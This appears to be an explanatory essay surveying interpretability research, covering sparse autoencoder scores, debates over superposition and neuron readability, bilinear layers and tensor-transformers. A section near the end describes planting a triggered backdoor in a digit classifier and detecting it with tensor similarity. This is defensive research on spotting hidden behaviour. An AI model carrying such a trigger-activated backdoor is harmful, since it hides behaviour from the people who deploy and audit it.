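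The current version of the paper supports his explanation. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity spreads across tokens. In trained models the spread grows in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models the spread tends to be lower and doesn't grow.

This defends autoencoders but not the scores. If a list of single words can match a trained model's features, a high average score is little evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model computes. The baselines in the 2023 paper would not have revealed this problem, because they were all different directions in the same trained networks. The problem is less serious for that paper, since Heap and colleagues found that random networks scored relatively poorly at the size of Pythia-70M and closed the gap only in larger models. The paper's editing test is better evidence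 because it measures the effect on the model's output. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the same worry, reporting that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in synthetic data and that random baselines nearly matched trained autoencoders.

### The cost of sparsity

Riggs Smith himself described a different problem in a LessWrong comment, writing that optimising for few active entries leads to feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with L" and a perpendicular one for "lion", and the word "lion" has both at strength 1. Using two separate entries gives a penalty of 2α. A single entry that points halfway between them can rebuild the activation at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41α. If the encoder's weights are separate from the dictionary, it can then learn to keep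 the "starts with L" entry off for lions.

The reconstruction is just as good and sparser, but the dictionary is now misleading. Someone who reads the "starts with L" entry will think the feature is general and won't know that it fails on "lion". Riggs Smith added that he was unsure what measure, other than the trade-off between sparsity and error, would capture what researchers want.

Sparsity is also the wrong assumption for some features. Autoencoders usually learn some dense entries, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, and it was unclear whether these were faults of training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the part of activation space that the dense entries covered at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on the rest, which learned almost no dense entries. When they instead removed the space covered by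 an equal number of sparse entries, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones, so the dense signal comes from the model.

Many of the dense entries form pairs that point in opposite directions. ReLU allows only positive strengths, so the autoencoder needs two entries to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some dense entries track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is always relevant to predicting the next token. Others promote words beginning with a particular letter, or regulate the certainty of the model's predictions. Still others seem to change meaning with the text. In one passage, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. If so, no fixed description of such an entry can be correct.

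Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoder research a lower priority in March 2025, after finding that ordinary linear probes, which are single directions fitted to labelled examples, detected harmful requests better than detectors built from autoencoder features. Building a probe requires knowing what to look for and collecting examples of it. The result is a strong reason to prefer probes where such examples exist, but it doesn't settle whether autoencoders can find things nobody thought to label.

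### Was superposition the problem?

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to undo superposition. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had largely misdiagnosed superposition. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example, a car feature in the image model InceptionV1 that appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now writes that nothing in the network recovers the car from this mixture, contrary to the usual reading that later neurons would. Cammarata also knows of no second published example with the right structure. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret.

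From a preliminary audit, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Much of the apparent confusion comes from neurons that begin responding to related text during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing.

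The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, a judge model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons had multiple unrelated roles, but usually only a few.

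Others had already reached similar conclusions. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as autoencoder entries. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. The same neuron can still contribute to unrelated facts at different times. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel.

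The most direct reply so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026). The group kept the limit of a 2.9% rise in loss and tested 23 models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to stay within that limit, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The group also found that the Goodfire figure leaves out a block that is active on every token. When that block is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. These results make a complete account of a large model look much harder, even if each neuron is readable. The group has not yet tested the 90% estimate but plans to do so next.

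Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs more compression, but not in the neurons. Most of the results in the 2023 paper are from the residual stream, where Huben and colleagues found individual coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions. Clean neurons would therefore weaken the case for autoencoders in MLP layers, where the 2023 method already performed worst, but would not replace them in the residual stream. Not everyone accepts that neurons are clean, and in August 2026 Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still treated them as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

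Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions the more basic idea that a direction represents one feature and that distance along it measures the feature's strength. Hewitt trained a single vector that made a model perform a different task at each of four strengths when added to its activations. In an autoencoder's dictionary, those four activations could all look like one feature at different strengths. Hewitt searched for a vector with this property, so the experiment does not show that the property is common in ordinary activations. But because such vectors exist, researchers have to test what a dictionary entry does at different strengths before giving it a single name.

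## Building networks that can be read from their weights

A sparse autoencoder learns from activations, so its dictionary depends on the text that researchers run through the network. The autoencoder can show which features are active on a piece of text, but not how the weights produced them. Riggs Smith ran into this problem with ReLU in 2023, and Lee Sharkey proposed a different kind of layer that year to avoid it.

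Riggs Smith builds his tensor networks from such layers. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and a tensor network represents a very large tensor as a product of small ones. Because these networks only multiply and add, every output is a polynomial in the inputs. However, researchers usually have to train a new network instead of studying one that people already use.

### The bilinear layer

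An ordinary MLP layer and a bilinear layer differ in one step:

MLP(x) = D(ReLU(Lx))

Bilinear(x) = D(Lx ⊙ Rx)

L, R and D are matrices of learned weights. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so (2, 3) ⊙ (4, 5) = (8, 15). Many current language models use a closely related layer called SwiGLU, D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx), where swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Removing swish leaves a bilinear layer.

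Two ReLU neurons can compute the distance between a and b. One bilinear neuron can compute the squared distance if L and R both read a − b:

(a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b²

For (3, 1) this gives 4. The coefficients form a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose entries are the weights on each pair of inputs. A bilinear layer has one such matrix for every output, and together these matrices form a three-dimensional tensor.

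We can split each matrix into perpendicular directions called eigenvectors. Each direction v adds λ(v · x)² to the output, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. In the example, the direction (0.71, −0.71) has eigenvalue 2 and (0.71, 0.71) has eigenvalue 0. So we know without running the layer that its output depends on the difference between a and b, not on their sum.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied this method to trained networks. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the main eigenvectors often looked like a stroke of the digit, and keeping only a handful of them reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In a six-layer language model trained on simple stories, they found a circuit that handles the word "not". One output feature promotes words such as "good" when the input contains both a negation and a feature that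 promotes words such as "bad".

The circuit works like a multiplication. If s is the strength of the sentiment feature and n the strength of the negation, then

sn = ¼(s + n)² − ¼(s − n)²

When s = 1 and n = 0, the two squares cancel. When both are 1, the first square is 1 and the second is 0. The real circuit had two large eigenvalues of nearly equal size and opposite sign, 0.62 and −0.66. Their eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.76 when the feature was active. The authors picked this circuit as a clear example, but two eigenvectors also gave a correlation above 0.75 for most active features in the three language models they tested.

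However, researchers must first specify which outputs the method should explain. For a digit classifier, these are the ten digits. For a deep language model, Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis still depended on data and missed whatever the autoencoders had missed.

### Attention and depth

Softmax is not a polynomial, so attention has to change as well. Riggs Smith gives each token two sets of queries and keys and multiplies the two scores:

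weight = (q₁ · k₁)(q₂ · k₂)

If "cat" scores 1.1 on the first set and 2 on the second, its weight is 2.2. Weights can be negative and do not have to sum to 1. A transformer with both changes is a tensor-transformer.

If every layer of a network computes a polynomial, the layers combine into a single polynomial. If one layer computes y = (a − b)² and the next computes y², the two together compute (a − b)⁴. A ReLU network has no single formula of this kind, because each combination of active neurons gives a different linear function.

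The combined formula quickly becomes too large to write out. With 512 inputs, one bilinear layer has about 262,000 coefficients per output, and two layers together have about 69 billion. Riggs Smith acknowledged in a comment on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* that expanding every term would fail for this reason. Practical methods keep the layers separate and calculate only the quantities needed.

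Researchers sometimes steer a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Riggs Smith explained that the weights show how such a vector interacts with itself and with directions from earlier layers, but not with a particular input token, since the token is not in the weights. His models are not pure tensor networks, because they rescale queries and keys in a non-polynomial way, which he hopes to avoid in future.

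### What the change costs

People who heard about this work kept asking Riggs Smith whether the networks were any good, so he trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text. Each model combined SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention. He compared how much training each needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

SwiGLU and bilinear layers performed almost equally well. Bilinear attention did slightly worse, and the full tensor-transformer needed about 4% more batches of data. Pearce and colleagues had similarly found that bilinear layers matched SwiGLU for the same training time and were slightly worse for the same amount of data.

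Riggs Smith's overall estimate for bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. This range is a personal judgement, and the 4% figure has several weaknesses:

- **Size.** In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, about 124 million parameters, the tensor versions did much worse. He doubts that they simply improve with scale. The training code he used had been tuned for softmax attention at the smaller size, so that comparison was probably unfair to them. Only runs with separately tuned settings at several sizes could tell the two explanations apart.
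- **Parameters.** The second set of queries and keys gave the models with bilinear attention about 10% more parameters. He tried differential attention as a fairer comparison, but it performed so badly that he suspected a bug or poor settings.
- **Speed.** Softmax attention ran much faster because it has highly optimised GPU code. He didn't write equivalent code for bilinear attention and assumed that both took the same time per step.

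Bilinear attention could eventually be faster on long texts. Softmax needs all of a token's scores before it can turn them into weights, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. Without softmax, the model can combine the keys and values first and let every query read from the result. If n is the number of tokens and d the length of each query, the costs are roughly

softmax: n²d

bilinear: nd³

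Bilinear attention therefore needs less computation than softmax attention when n is greater than d². Riggs Smith uses d = 128, so the crossover is at 16,384 tokens. He writes 1,600, apparently by mistake, since his calculation just above gives 1.6 × 10⁴. Bilinear attention would need about ten times as much computation as softmax at 1,600 tokens, and about a sixtieth as much at a million.

The saving comes with a loss of expressivity. The table of attention weights between all pairs of tokens can have at most d² independent rows, while softmax has no such limit. The limit has no effect on texts shorter than d² tokens, so it begins to matter at the same length as the saving. The experiment did not compare the models on long texts, so how much the limit would hurt is unknown.

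The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models still use gated layers such as SwiGLU and concludes that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch, which would make existing models harder to study. That conclusion may be too strict, since Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-Based Decomposition*, fine-tuned an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, into a bilinear variant.

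### Comparing whole networks

Tensor similarity uses the algebra to measure how alike two networks are. It is the cosine similarity of their full weight tensors:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The score is the sum of the two tensors' entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. A score of 1 means the networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor.

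The tensors need some preparation first. Suppose one network computes x₁·x₂ and another computes x₂·x₁. The function is the same, but L and R have swapped roles, and the weights are in different places:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) | rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) |
| After symmetrisation | rows (0, ½) and (½, 0) | rows (0, ½) and (½, 0) |

The original matrices have their non-zero entries in different positions, so their cosine similarity is 0. Symmetrisation averages each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal, which raises the similarity to 1.

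Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also weight the entries so that ⟨A, B⟩ equals the average product of the two networks' outputs on random inputs from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The functions x₁² and x₂² share no coefficients, so they would score 0 without this weighting. With it they score ⅓, because their outputs are never negative and so tend to agree. The measure needs no dataset, but it assumes the inputs are Gaussian.

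For deep networks, the method symmetrises one layer at a time, because symmetrising the full tensor would require building it. This can miss equivalences. One network could multiply x₁x₂ by x₃x₄, and another could multiply x₁x₃ by x₂x₄. Both compute x₁x₂x₃x₄, but layer-by-layer symmetrisation gives them a similarity of 0. A score of 1 is therefore stronger evidence that two networks compute the same function than a low score is that they compute different ones.

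### Finding a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. They then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images "9". The resulting network classified 96% of images with the diamond as "9" and still classified 81% of clean test images correctly.

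They saved copies of the network throughout and compared them in pairs. The score below is the average similarity between copies from the same side of the change, minus the average similarity between copies from opposite sides. A higher score means the method separates the two sides more clearly.

| What they compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, by ordinary cosine | 0.15 |
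| Whole networks, by tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| The part of the tensor for "9", by tensor similarity | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change better than the other methods that did not use the trigger. The 0.43 is less impressive than it looks, because someone investigating an unknown backdoor would not know to look at "9". In a post about the paper, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that choosing this part in advance "would be cheating", though they think tracing the responsible weights would mostly lead there. The test also requires a copy of the network from before the attack, which a buyer who receives only the finished network would not have.

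The method did better on a network that learned to recognise 9s, forgot how when the authors removed them from its training data, and then relearned. Tensor similarity grouped the network that had forgotten with those that had never learned 9s, while ordinary cosine similarity showed little of this pattern. On a two-layer attention model trained on text, tensor similarity showed sharp changes that other methods blurred, but the authors did not investigate what had changed.

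The authors state two main limitations. The method works only for polynomial networks, which excludes most leading models, and the experiments give stronger evidence that it can detect a change than that it can find the components responsible. Its accuracy also depends on the assumption that inputs are Gaussian. On a toy task with nine kinds of input, the correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of them. It fell to 0.61 for the ninth, where one input was always −10, because many weights no longer affected the answer.

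A reader of the post objected that, for language models, much of the measured difference would come from their behavior on random strings. Riggs Smith replied that for him this was "a feature (not a bug)", and that researchers could replace the Gaussian weighting with one based on their own data. His answer makes sense for backdoors, since an unknown trigger might look random. It is less convincing if the goal is to learn whether two models treat ordinary English the same way. Reweighting would help, but it would make the comparison depend on a dataset again.

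### The toy-language proposal

Tensor similarity can show that two networks differ without explaining what either of them does. Riggs Smith says he cannot yet interpret a tensor-transformer the size of GPT-2 small, and that even a language task and some toy algorithms are "REALLY HARD". He thinks the main obstacle is conceptual. With a tensor network, researchers can calculate almost anything they can define, but they do not yet have good definitions of a feature, a circuit or simplicity.

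He therefore suggests starting with a language whose rules he already knows. In a project proposal for mentees at Pivotal, a research fellowship, he proposed building one from patterns researchers have found in transformers. A bigram rule predicts a word from the one before it, and a skip rule also uses an earlier word. An induction rule repeats whatever followed the same word last time. Researchers would train tensor-transformers on this language and try to recover the rules from the weights.

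Logan Riggs Smith has trained a first example, a model with two attention layers. In its language, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%, and these statistics are visible in the weights that link input words to output words. The language also has four skip rules, such as predicting "at" after "beach" and then "big", with up to eight words between them. Two are easy to see in the attention weights. The other two appear as negative numbers, because the model multiplies a negative attention weight by a negative output to get a positive prediction, so someone looking only for large positive weights would miss them.

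The proposal includes adding harder patterns such as nested brackets, checking whether models must learn some rules before others, and studying how one part of a model suppresses or corrects another. Each round should reveal new patterns to include in the next language. Riggs Smith hopes this could eventually let language models automate much of the work.

Known rules make it much easier to test an interpretability tool, but they describe the data, and a network could learn to make the right predictions through a different mechanism. Researchers therefore still have to check their account of the network against its weights. Riggs Smith expects the results to apply directly to real language models because the architecture and task are similar. That is plausible for common patterns such as induction, but real text also contains patterns that nobody has named, so nobody could include them in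 data built from known rules.

### Black boxes and interpretable models

In May 2026 Riggs Smith argued on LessWrong that interpretable models can be useful without replacing general ones. Companies could use black boxes where mistakes do little harm, such as in proofs that a computer can check, and narrow interpretable models in banking, medicine and electricity grids. He calls a model interpretable if people can cleanly debug it and make strong claims about its robustness.

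He argues that models ten times less efficient but completely interpretable would support a multi-billion-dollar industry. Specialised models are also already small, and he gives a range of 10 to 150 million parameters for medical imaging. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that opacity keeps AI out of many applications, which gives some support to the idea that there is demand for interpretable models.

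Riggs Smith also expects a working alternative to make regulation easier, and he gives two precedents:

- In 1987 the American College of Radiology offered voluntary accreditation for the quality of mammography images. Only half of providers applied, and only half of those passed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992.
- In 1982 seven people died after taking Tylenol that someone had laced with cyanide. The Food and Drug Administration required tamper-evident packaging within two months, which was possible because manufacturers already knew how to make it.

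These cases support his point that regulators can act faster when a solution exists. But inspectors could check an image or a seal against a clear standard, and interpretability has no comparable test yet. A regulator would need such a test before it could require interpretable models.

It is also doubtful that narrow models can compete with general ones. A hospital would care about accuracy as well as transparency, and a general model may handle unusual cases that a small one has never learned. Riggs Smith suggests that large labs could train a general model first and then distil single tasks from it into interpretable models. This could preserve some of the general model's ability, but someone would have to show that the small model keeps enough of it. His estimate of 15% covers only the change of architecture, and he expects that training a network to be easier to interpret would reduce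 performance further.

### Will it work?

Riggs Smith gives tensor networks a 40% chance of solving interpretability completely. He is "extremely pessimistic" about mechanistic interpretability without them, meaning that he expects other approaches to make progress too slowly. He has not explained how he arrived at 40%, which looks high given that no one can yet read even a small tensor-transformer.

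*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a researcher at OpenAI, describes another approach, which is to train networks with very few connections. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. The sparse networks handle behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result in a day. Like tensor networks, they have to be trained from scratch, but they have so far produced simpler explanations of language behaviour. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in ordinary models are already readable, there is less reason to change the architecture. But the nonlinearities between layers, which tensor networks address, would remain.

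A commenter on the OpenAI researcher's post doubts that anyone can fully understand a large model, because the world is very detailed, models learn much of that detail, and no person can keep it all in mind. The commenter considers answering a single question perfectly nearly as hard, since it requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer.

Tensor networks may have an advantage on that last point. Pearce and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure all the weights that a circuit leaves out and use them to prove a limit on how much the rest of the layer can change its output. They offer this as a possibility for one layer, but the limit would have to stay tight across many layers to be useful in a language model.
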